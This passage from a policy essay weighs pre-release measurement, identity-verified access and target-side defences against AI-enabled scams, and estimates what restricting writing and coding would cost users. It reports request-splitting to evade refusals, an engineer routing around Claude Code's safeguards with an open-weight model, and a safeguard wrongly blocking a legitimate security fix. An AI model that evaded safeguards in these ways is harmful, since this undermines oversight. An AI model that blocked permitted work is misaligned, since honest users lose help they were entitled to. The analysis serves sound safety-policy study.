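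Google could partly fill this gap with the lower "tracked" levels it introduced in April 2026, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. It has set them for weapons and misaligned models but not for manipulation, and it says it may add others.

### Measuring without gating

A developer can count high-volume harm before release by measuring it, for example by testing how much a new model would help scammers and reporting the result. Counting can also mean gating, where the developer then restricts the ability because of that harm.

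Measuring mainly costs the developer, which has to pay staff and study participants. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests, and users lose little except time if the release is delayed. Gating, by contrast, restricts everyone who uses the ability. The two main objections to a scam threshold are that legitimate use far exceeds misuse and that harmful requests look like harmless ones. Both are objections to gating, not to studying how much more money scammers would make.

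OpenAI's first framework separated rating a risk from blocking a release to some extent. It rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area, and the company could release a model rated Medium. Mowshowitz admits that the two lower ratings could seem useless, since they didn't block releases. He still regrets losing them because they helped people compare models and ask what might make the next one more dangerous.

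Measuring also avoids the problem that every current model would cross a scam threshold. A developer can report that a new model's messages deceive 5% more people than the old model's, without deciding which percentage is too high. Banks and email providers could use the figure to prepare, and outsiders could use it to judge whether the developer was putting enough effort into enforcement after release.

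Requiring developers only to measure high-volume harm would satisfy most of the arguments for assessing it early. Etzioni's worry about increasingly persuasive models is a reason to test repeatedly, and Bogen objects to companies that stop monitoring a risk as it grows. The argument from volume requires an estimate of the total harm. Only Mowshowitz's extreme case, a model that can talk almost anyone into anything, clearly requires more, because measuring that ability does little good if the company releases the model anyway. But such a model could cause severe harm, so a capability threshold for catastrophes could cover it. With early measurement, the company would know when a model was near that threshold.

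The total harm from a scam is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss. Suppose a gang sends a million messages a month, one in 50,000 succeeds, and each victim loses $5,000. The gang takes $100,000 a month. If a new model doubles the success rate, the gang takes $200,000. If the model also saves enough labour for the gang to send ten times as many messages, the gang takes $2 million. A persuasion study would detect the doubling but not the larger effect of the extra messages, so developers would also have to test how much work the model saves. They would learn how many criminals actually use it only after release.

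The tests also differ from real fraud. Google's participants had agreed to take part and were deciding whether to sign a petition or make a donation, whereas a scam victim may believe that someone is emptying their bank account. Researchers can't ethically defraud people to measure how well a model does it. The study shows that a company can measure persuasion before release, which partly answers the complaint that persuasion is too hard to test, but it gives only a rough idea of future losses.

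A company might also fear that measuring will lead to gating. The EU's Code formally links the two by requiring a company that finds an unacceptable risk to act on it. Even without such a rule, a report that a model doubled scammers' income would bring demands to restrict it. A developer that expected this would have a reason to design a test its model could easily pass, so measurement without gating works best when outsiders run some of the tests.

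### The cost of acting on the result

If a developer restricts a capability, legitimate users may lose some of its benefits. Defenders of early assessment reply that safeguards can be narrow. Samwald and colleagues write that better safety methods should address a risk "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", and they acknowledge that this takes more technical effort than a blunt restriction. Google DeepMind (2026) hopes that measuring both how often models manipulate people and how well the manipulation works will lead to more targeted safeguards.

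The Code's example of a narrow safeguard comes from biology, where a company might block help with weapons and leave most medical research alone. This approach is harder to apply to scams because the safeguard has to use information other than the text. A developer could look for accounts that write thousands of messages in the name of the same bank, and leave alone a customer who writes it one letter. The Code also allows developers to offer tools to others, which could include software that helps email providers recognise AI-written fraud.

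These safeguards leave most users unaffected because they do not restrict the ability to write. They are much the same as the monitoring and enforcement that supporters of separate instruments already favour. The remaining disagreement is whether a developer should have to estimate the harm and have these safeguards working before it releases the model, or may wait to build them until misuse appears.

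## The cases for verifying users or protecting targets instead of limiting capabilities

Narrow safeguards work only if a developer can tell scammers from other users, and the text of a request rarely reveals the difference. One response is to verify users' identities and loosen the safeguards for those who can prove they have a good reason to ask. Another is to leave the capability unrestricted and defend the inboxes, browsers and networks that criminals attack.

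### The access-controls proposal

Evžen Wybitul of ETH Zurich begins *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* by asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might want to know this, and so might someone hoping to alter a virus to evade the immune system. A model that refuses to answer fails the researcher, but one that answers may help the attacker, who can split a plainly dangerous request into ordinary questions like this one.

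Wybitul argues that the usual safety methods can't settle such cases. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, removes it for the researcher as well. Refusal training and classifiers respond to context, but nearly all of that context comes from what the user types, and an attacker can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory. Making the model harder to trick doesn't help either, because an attacker can ask the question about proteins without using a trick. The missing information has to come from outside the conversation, in a form that is hard to fake.

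His scheme has four parts:

1. Content categories: experts sort sensitive topics by field and risk. For a dangerous pathogen, they would separate knowledge about obtaining it, growing it and purifying it, and judge how often each piece serves harmless ends.
2. Verification mechanisms: the developer decides what proof each category requires. In Wybitul's example, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.
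3. Content classification: as the model writes, the system checks whether the answer falls into a restricted category.
4. System responses: if the user lacks the right credential, the system can refuse and explain which one is needed. If the classifier is unsure, the system might let the model answer but keep a detailed log or review the answer first.

A one-time identity check costs less than $2 per user. It lets investigators trace misuse to a person, which may deter some people from trying, though it doesn't prove that someone is honest.

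The classification step was the least developed in 2025. Training a separate model for each group of users would be secure but very expensive, so Wybitul suggested one model with removable modules for sensitive subjects, which was then an untested idea. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested a version of it. The researchers attached small modules to a model and trained each one on texts about a single subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Switching a module off removed most of the model's ability in that subject, about as thoroughly as if it had never seen the texts. The method worked in models with up to 5 billion parameters, and supporting five combinations of abilities took a fifth of the training that separate models would have needed. The researchers checked whether limited retraining would restore an ability, and they expect an attacker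 with more data could recover part of it.

This method requires texts that a developer can label by subject. Virology papers are easy to label, but persuasive writing appears in adverts, sermons, newspaper columns and cover letters, so nearly all of it would end up in the shared part of the model. Roland and colleagues also left mainstream programming languages in the shared part and made a module only for Lisp, a rarely used language. Removable modules may therefore help control access to specialised knowledge, but they are little help with the abilities most people use.

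The burden on honest users depends on how a developer applies the scheme. If it asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, nobody is worse off, because a user can still accept the refusal. But to stop attackers from splitting up dangerous requests, it must also restrict answers that it used to give freely. Wybitul estimates the largest burden this could create in pathogen biology by searching the topics of a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for words such as "virus" and "genome". Requiring verification for every match would affect 0.85% of requests.

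The same calculation gives a very different result for writing, which made up 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages in June 2025. The two figures come from different products and measure slightly different things, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap.

Wybitul acknowledges several weaknesses. Linking people's identities to their questions risks surveillance and leaks. Some researchers live in countries that don't issue the necessary certificates, so he suggests that developers approve them by hand in the meantime. Classifiers will sometimes block the wrong answers. Finally, some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. Persuasive writing is an extreme case, since a fraudulent letter has no separate dangerous part. Wybitul expects that developers in many fields may prefer to leave access as it is.

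### Verified access in cybersecurity

OpenAI and Anthropic have applied a similar idea in cybersecurity, where honest and criminal work overlap heavily but many professionals can prove what they do. OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on February 5, 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates the overlap with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the software or someone who wants to break into it.

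In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that individuals could qualify with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processes. The most thoroughly vetted customers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work and to analyse software without seeing its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised objective criteria and increasingly automated checks, because the company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

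OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how verification changed GPT-5.5's responses to requests involving a published flaw in a popular web-programming tool. Without verification, a user who asked for code to exploit the flaw got a refusal or safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 built a vulnerable test server and the code to attack it. It still declined to attack a live website, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared that attack and tried it on a test system. OpenAI still blocked verified users of GPT-5.5 from using it to steal credentials, hide inside a network, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems.

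OpenAI has since renamed the programme, which by August had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). On October 6, Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks |
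| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and research into software flaws |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

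Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that take a service offline. Verification loosens only its cyber safeguards, not those for biology or other fields. OpenAI's terms for government users forbid phishing. Neither programme is designed to give users more freedom to write persuasively.

The wait for approval depends on the tier of access. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each application with the US government. An individual must show a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without an established reputation needs at least a year of business registration,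 two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent client work.

OpenAI requires individuals to pass an identity check, pay for an eligible plan and protect their accounts with a physical security key. Applicants to both programmes usually have to give up some confidentiality. Anthropic retains members' data to look for misuse, except for organisations that already hold an exemption for its strongest models. OpenAI's approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which the company stores none of a customer's requests. OpenAI also makes customers pay third-party claims that arise from a violation of the programme's terms, and it removes the usual cap on their liability.

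Individuals who verify their identity get less access than verified organisations do. OpenAI reduces refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only for customers with Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for. An independent researcher who submits her ID and buys a security key still faces the standard safeguards on the best model. In April OpenAI said it wanted to help legitimate defenders "large and small", but by November it had only partly done so. Anthropic also restricts individuals to its lowest tier, but that tier covers its newest Mythos model.

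Verification can fail even when an applicant would qualify. In the angry post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), techtipsy, a product engineer, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting for approval, sending in an ID and giving up data protections to secure a service they were already responsible for, and finished the job with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

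Anthropic says that people can patch known issues without joining its programme, so it probably didn't intend this refusal. We can't tell from one complaint how often this happens. But it illustrates a weakness in the claim that verification leaves honest users no worse off, because many will never apply. They may need the ability only once, or find applying more trouble than the task, so they face the same restriction as other unverified users.

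### From security professionals to everyone who writes

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, but OpenAI's programme had reached only thousands of individuals when it expanded in April. Checking far more users may still be affordable. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a scammer. At $2 per check, a developer would spend $20,000 for each scammer among the users it verified, about half the average loss in a single fraud complaint to the FBI. If the checks reliably stopped scammers, they could easily prevent more in losses than they cost.

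An identity check doesn't show what someone intends to write. Security professionals can offer evidence of their work, such as certificates or public credit for finding a flaw, but nothing comparable exists for persuasive writing or most coding. A person who builds login pages for a living may have only those pages as evidence, and a teenager building one for a school project has even less.

Writers have no meaningful credential to check, so the main benefit of verifying them would be accountability. A developer could keep a banned user from opening another account, and the police would have a name to investigate. This would probably deter casual offenders, but a professional gang could use a stolen identity, pay someone else to pass the check, or switch to an open-weight model whose provider doesn't verify users.

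A developer could also keep its weaker models open to all and verify only the users of stronger ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes such tiers, with simple teaching models widely available and stricter controls on more capable ones. Towards the top of its middle tier, users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring, so that "someone identifiable is accountable" for what the model does. Tiered access would spare many people the identity check, but it wouldn't prevent many scams, because even older and weaker models can write a convincing email.

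Verification is more practical when it depends on how someone uses a model. A developer could let people write ordinary letters anonymously and ask for identification only from accounts that produce thousands of messages a day. Far fewer people need that many messages, and many of them represent businesses that can prove they exist. A gang could spread its work over many accounts to avoid the identification check, though this would take more effort and might look suspicious.

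If a developer required everyone to verify, it would exclude some groups more than others. OpenAI's security programme is closed to anyone under 18 and to people in some regions, and Anthropic's is closed to users of its free plan. Similar rules for writing would affect students, people who can't afford a subscription, and anyone without a government document. Some people who have documents would also have good reasons not to show them. An employee drafting a complaint about her employer, or a dissident writing an appeal, may not want a company to hold a record connecting the text to a passport.

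Mistakes would also matter more if verification covered more people. A technical fault led OpenAI to remove access from some individual members of Daybreak Blue, and the company apologised and asked them to apply again. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification. Such problems seriously inconvenience a few people in a small professional programme, but if an identity system wrongly rejected 1% of a billion users, ten million people would lose help with their writing.

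Verification can exempt security professionals from a restriction that doesn't affect most other people's work. But almost everyone would need an exemption from a restriction on persuasive writing.

### Defending the inbox and leaving the model alone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Wybitul that a model lacks the context to judge many requests, but they would put most of the defences elsewhere. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) develops the phishing example from their earlier essay. An attacker who wants to break into a large company scans social media for employees, picks some who have revealed personal details, sends each of them a tailored email and uses the passwords that come back. A marketing team might also ask a model for a persuasive email to a named person, based on that person's public profile. Only the criminal's own software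 combines the steps into an attack, and the model has no access to that software.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving the model more information would create new dangers. A model with broad access to users' personal data could leak it, and security engineers normally try to give each part of a system only the access it needs. This objection applies less to Wybitul's scheme, which keeps credentials in a separate database and gives the model no information about the user. The developer would still have to collect and protect those records.

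The problem extends beyond email. A disinformation campaign could use even a model that never wrote a false sentence, because a propagandist can ask it for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay for AI Snake Oil cites research on vaccine hesitancy that found true but misleading information on social media had 50 times the effect of false information.

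Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to stop attacks where they reach people or computers. An email scanner can look for suspicious patterns, and a browser can refuse to open a known malicious site. If the victim opens a harmful attachment anyway, the operating system may prevent it from reaching other files. Companies can also train staff to recognise the signs of an attack. These defences developed over decades against attacks by people. A spam filter will sometimes hide a legitimate message, but the sender can reach the recipient some other way.

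They would handle other fields similarly. For software, they recommend finding and repairing flaws before criminals use them, and AI can help with this. Google, for example, has added language models to tools that search open-source programs for bugs. If developers made their models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose that help, while determined attackers could still train their own models. For biological weapons, they would focus on purchases of materials and orders of synthetic DNA.

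Narayanan and Kapoor still support some limits on models. They want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also call a blanket refusal to produce nude images "a worthwhile tradeoff", but consider a blanket refusal to write emails hard to justify. A model lacks context in both cases, since it can't tell whether the person in a picture has consented or whether an email is for marketing or phishing. They reach different conclusions by comparing what legitimate users would lose, so their opposition to restricting everyday writing depends on that comparison as much as on the limits of what a model can know.

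The best place for a safeguard can vary from one misuse to another. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others further along, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to this view than their title suggests. They also want developers to review an account's history for misuse, because investigators may be able to compare past requests with a real attack.

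### Whether defences can keep up

A defence that works today may be too weak once attackers have better tools. Suppose an email provider blocks 99% of a gang's million messages, so that 10,000 get through. If AI lets the gang send ten million, the provider has to block 99.9% to keep the number at 10,000. It has to do this without discarding more legitimate mail, even as the gang's messages become more varied and harder to recognise.

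Browsers and operating systems, two of the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against phishing, are also under pressure from AI. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to consistently break through the protections that modern versions of both use to contain an attack. Anthropic concludes that defences based on the previous year's assumptions are "already behind".

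Attackers can also adopt new tools sooner than their targets. A hospital has to find the money, choose a product and install it without interrupting care, while a criminal needs only access to a model. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more generally that the most aggressive adopters of AI determine how fast it spreads. The group expects AI to begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, and thinks present judgements about what AI cannot do will be worthless after that.

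Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they write that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. They don't expect a smooth transition, and they think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They also accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

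But they expect restrictions to gain only a few months, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. To gain more time, governments would have to control those models too, along with much of the research behind them. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the US government's attempt to limit encryption software, which criminals could use to hide their messages. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is useful because encryption also has far more honest users than criminal ones, but one example doesn't prove that every dual-use technology will turn out as well.

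Delaying access to a capability by a few months could be valuable if defenders use the time to repair specific software flaws. Delay does much less against scams, because models that write persuasive emails are already widely available and a software update can't stop a victim from trusting a scammer.

A defence against a catastrophe may fail before anyone has a chance to improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a defence outside the model can still act before the harm, as when a company screens DNA orders before a terrorist has a pathogen. But one missed DNA order might be enough to start a pandemic, whereas an email filter that misses one fraudulent message in a hundred still prevents most of the fraud. This supports extra safeguards in the model for pathogens, even if email scanners are the better answer to phishing.

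Protecting targets also moves the cost of misuse to people who didn't build the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They think developers should pay part of it because developers profit from the beneficial uses, but see no legal way to require this.

Developers have begun to help protect targets voluntarily. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. On September 3 OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. These programmes combine verification with the protection of targets, since approved defenders can use powerful models to find flaws before criminals do. They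 mainly address attacks on computers. People targeted by AI-written scams, such as a convincing message from a supposed grandchild in trouble, depend instead on email providers, phone companies or banks, which earn nothing from the model that wrote the message.

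## How much value would be lost if writing and coding were restricted

The argument for leaving everyday AI abilities unrestricted assumes that honest users would lose a lot under restrictions. No one seems to have measured that loss directly. Economists have instead asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI, and have compared people doing the same work with and without it.

### What people would accept to give up AI

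*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest estimate. It measures consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Most people pay little or nothing for AI, so sales figures are almost useless for measuring this value. Instead, the study asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month in exchange for a sum of money. Each user received one offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

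Nobody names a price in this design, so the researchers infer prices from the share of people who accept each sum. They fit a curve to the answers, in which more people accept as the offer rises. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would take. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals between $0 and $500, which amounts to adding up, for every dollar in that range, the share of users who would still say no. The yearly total is then:

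Consumer surplus = mean monthly valuation × number of users × 12

In July 2025 the average valuation was $98 a month per user. With about 99 million American users aged 18 to 64, that gives $116 billion a year. By March 2026 the average had risen to $124.50 and the number of users to 115 million, which gives $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update, *What is generative AI worth?*, put the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The average valuation fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users.

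Companies collect only a small part of this value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that puts worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025 at $14.2 billion, about a twelfth of the surplus in the United States alone. A developer that judged a restriction by the subscriptions it expected to lose would therefore miss most of what its users would lose.

The value is very unevenly spread. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. If each refusal counts as $500, that 12% contributes about $60 of the $124.50 mean. The median was around $3 in July 2025 (the paper gives both $3.39 and $2.27) and 52 cents in a smaller survey in late 2024. AI has quickly become more valuable to the typical user, but most of the total value still goes to a minority who depend on it heavily.

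The survey's weaknesses could bias its estimate in either direction. The offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they would really lose access and get paid. The participants came from Prolific, an online survey panel, so they may be more comfortable with technology than other users. The $500 cap and leaving out users over 64 both lower the estimate. Going without AI for a year may also be more than twelve times as bad as going without it for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect any bias to be similar in each survey, which makes the estimated growth more reliable than the estimated level.

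This is good evidence of what AI as a whole is worth to Americans, but much weaker evidence about writing or coding. In the March survey, 54% of respondents used AI for writing (including editing, translation and summaries), and 40% used it for technical help with mathematics, programming or data analysis. The researchers compared people who were alike in other respects, including how often they used AI. Those who got technical help were 6.4 percentage points less likely to accept an offer, so they valued AI more. Those who used it for writing were 2.9 points less likely to accept, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a survey of this size.

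Help with writing may still be worth a lot. The margin of error for writing is about 7 points, so the true effect could be as large as the one for technical help. The comparison also holds constant how often people use AI, which was the strongest predictor. If a woman values AI because she drafts letters with it every day, her answers would count mainly toward the effect of frequent use, and little toward the effect of writing.

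### How much of the use is writing and coding

A rough way to value each ability is to divide the total value by its share of AI use. The 2025 study by OpenAI and David Deming found that writing made up 24% of ChatGPT messages and technical help 5%, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, another summary of the same study, gives 28.1% for writing, probably because it averages over a longer period. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that creating written and visual material was still the most common work use on individual accounts, although its share was declining.

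In an analysis published in March, Anthropic (2026) found that tasks from computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 35% of conversations on Claude's website. In June, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced. Written work such as documents and presentations made up about a third, and code and other technical work about a sixth. The March and June figures for coding aren't directly comparable, because the first counts tasks by occupation and the second counts finished products. Neither covers work done in Claude Code.

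Applying ChatGPT's usage shares to the $183 billion would value writing at $44 billion a year and technical help at $9 billion. Using Claude's share would value technical work at about $30 billion, more than three times as much. Both calculations assume that every message is worth the same, so a request for a synonym counts as much as one that repairs a payroll program. Usage shares are better evidence of how many people would notice a restriction than of how much they would lose.

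The totals also overstate how much writing a scam filter would affect, because much of what they count as writing is translation, summaries or stories, which few scammers need. No company publishes a share for persuasive writing, but Anthropic's more detailed categories come closer to measuring it. Email drafts made up 7% of work conversations, and four-fifths of the conversations that produced marketing content were for work. A scam filter would mainly check text like these emails and marketing content, which people often need for their jobs.

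### Trials with writers

The best-known trial of AI writing is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave about 450 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the US Senate, reports that those given access finished about 40% faster and that their work was 18% better on average. The weaker writers gained the most.

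Later trials used more realistic work. Rinehart describes one with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, in which those who used an AI tool spent 31% less time on email but just as long in meetings. In a trial published in April 2026, 137 law students completed six legal tasks with either a tool that searched legal sources or an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the tasks, and quality improved on at least four. Neither result is about persuasion specifically, though legal briefs have to persuade judges and many work emails make requests.

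*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review maintained by the economist Alex Imas, describes the trial closest to persuasive writing, in which 2,310 people edited adverts with either another person or an AI. Those working with AI were about 73% more productive per person at writing the text, while pairs of people did better with images. The researchers then ran the adverts and measured how many people clicked on them. The productivity gain goes to the advertiser, and readers may or may not benefit from being persuaded.

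When weighing a restriction, it matters who benefits from AI as well as how much they benefit. Imas describes a 2026 experiment in Argentina in which 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant. AI improved everyone's scores, but it helped less-educated people more and closed about three-quarters of the gap between them and better-educated people. The researchers think the assistant made up for weaker abstract reasoning and written communication. If the same is true of ordinary letters, a restriction would most hurt people who find writing hardest, such as a tenant who knows she is owed a repair but doesn't know how to demand it.

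### Trials with programmers

Early coding trials also found large gains. In 2023, programmers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished a single exercise 55.8% faster than those without it. Across three company trials with nearly 5,000 developers, those with an assistant completed 26% more pull requests, which are pieces of finished code submitted for review. The success rate of builds, which are attempts to turn code into a working program, fell by 5.5 percentage points. These trials all tested tools that completed a programmer's lines, whereas current agents write and test whole programs.

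In METR's first trial, by contrast, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The trial, in early 2025, covered 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They believed AI had made them 20% faster. Any estimate that relies on people's own impressions could be wrong in the same way, including most estimates of time saved at work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now finished 18% sooner with AI, with a margin of error from 38% sooner to 9% later. The 47 new developers finished 4% sooner, with a range from 15% sooner to 9% later. Both ranges include zero, but METR (2026) believes the real gain is probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back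 some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty hours.

This problem ruined the trial as a measure of speed, but it does show something about how much developers value AI. Some turned down $50 an hour to work on tasks of their own choosing because they would have had to do half of them without AI. In effect, they refused an offer like the one in the consumer survey, with real money at stake. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, so the lower rate may explain part of their reluctance.

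In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR doubts that the effect is so large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between AI's perceived and measured effects, and a preliminary look at respondents' work suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

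Companies' records are more recent than any of these trials, but they don't compare randomly chosen groups. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company produced more code per person as its staff adopted AI agents, and that the same employees produced more after they took up new tools. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. People could no longer read everything the agents wrote, and checking it had become the bottleneck. Anthropic sells these tools and its staff are unusually good at using them, so other companies would probably gain less.

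More code can also mean more work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. Counting finished code therefore overstates the value that would be lost under a restriction, because somebody else would have had to fix some of that code.

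AI can even harm people who are still learning. In a trial Imas describes, 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it, and were not significantly faster. But a restriction meant to stop misuse would not target learners, so it would prevent little of this harm.

### Why the gains are hard to find in the wider economy

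Evidence that AI's time savings have made workers and firms better off is mixed so far. A study of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI found almost no effect on their earnings, hours or wages two years after ChatGPT's launch, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. Rinehart reports that the average time saved was only 2.8%. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, more than 80% said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

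Other results are more positive. A study of more than 12,000 European firms estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. By March 2026 Imas had come to think that American productivity statistics were beginning to show the effect of AI. In a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser had no significant overall effect on revenue or profit, but the stronger businesses did about 15% better with it and the weaker ones 8% to 10% worse. Averages can therefore be misleading, because gains for some businesses may offset losses for others.

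Users could still lose something from a restriction even if studies find that AI has no effect on wages. If a clerk finishes her letters an hour early and goes for a walk, her pay stays the same, but a restriction would take away that hour. The wage finding is, however, a reason to doubt the common method of multiplying the time saved in a trial by the wages of everyone who writes or codes. Writing and coding are only part of most jobs, and the time people save on them may be taken up by meetings, reviews and waiting for colleagues. Most of these studies also cover years before agents became common, so they may be a poor guide to how much value would be lost by restricting coding today.

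### What users could fall back on

The $183 billion is the value of having AI tools at all. The value lost to a restriction is smaller, because users keep every unrestricted use and can often do the restricted work another way. They might try another company's model, settle for a weaker one, or do the work themselves.

If only one company restricts an ability, most people can probably switch to another company's product easily. Respondents in the consumer survey used 2.6 AI products on average. Those who used several did not value AI more than those who used one, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues think may mean the tools are close substitutes. They also found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers did not take a tool away and observe what people switched to. An employee whose company has approved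 only one model may not be free to switch, and a programmer who has built her work around one tool would need time to change tools.

If all the leading companies imposed the same restriction on their best models, users would have to rely on weaker ones. Participants in Noy and Zhang's writing trial worked 40% faster with a version of ChatGPT that is now far out of date, so someone writing an ordinary letter with an old model would probably keep much of the benefit.

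Coding depends more on having a strong model than writing does. METR found that experienced developers were slower with the AI tools of early 2025 but probably faster with those available later that year, which suggests that they would lose most of their gain if they had to return to even slightly older tools. The older tools did help with simpler work. Users' choices also suggest that model strength matters more for coding. Anthropic found that Opus, its most capable line of models at the time, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of ordinary chats and office tasks. A restriction on only the newest models is therefore likely to hurt programmers more than people who use AI for writing.

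Restricting only the newest models would do little about scams, because old models can already write scam emails. Honest users would also lose little, because they could use the old models too. To affect scammers, a restriction would have to cover cheap, old and openly available models as well. Honest users would then have only their own writing to fall back on, and the loss would approach the full value of AI help with persuasive text.

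People who rely on a tool may also lose more when it is taken away than they gained from it. Rinehart cites an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and did better while they had it. Once they lost access, they did 17% worse than students who had never used it. Adults who write letters with AI may not lose skill in the same way, but a restriction imposed in 2026 would affect many people who have written with AI for years.

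### An illustration of the benefit forgone

These pieces fit into a simple formula:

Benefit forgone = total value × share of use affected × share of value lost in each affected use

Suppose that a restriction affects 5% of all AI use in the United States, and that each affected use loses half its value because people find an imperfect substitute. The $183 billion total then implies a loss of about $4.6 billion a year. The 5% and the half are assumptions chosen for illustration, and neither comes from a measurement. Other assumptions give very different results:

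| Restriction | Use affected | Value lost in each affected use | Loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow, with good substitutes | 1% | 10% | $0.2 billion |
| Narrow, with poor substitutes | 5% | 50% | $4.6 billion |
| All writing, with good substitutes | 25% | 10% | $4.6 billion |
| All writing, with poor substitutes | 25% | 50% | $23 billion |

The two middle rows show the same loss of value, although one restriction affects five times as much use as the other. A developer that slightly weakens its model's help with all writing can do as much damage as one that badly impairs help with a small part of it. The slight, widespread damage would be harder to notice because few users would have a serious complaint.

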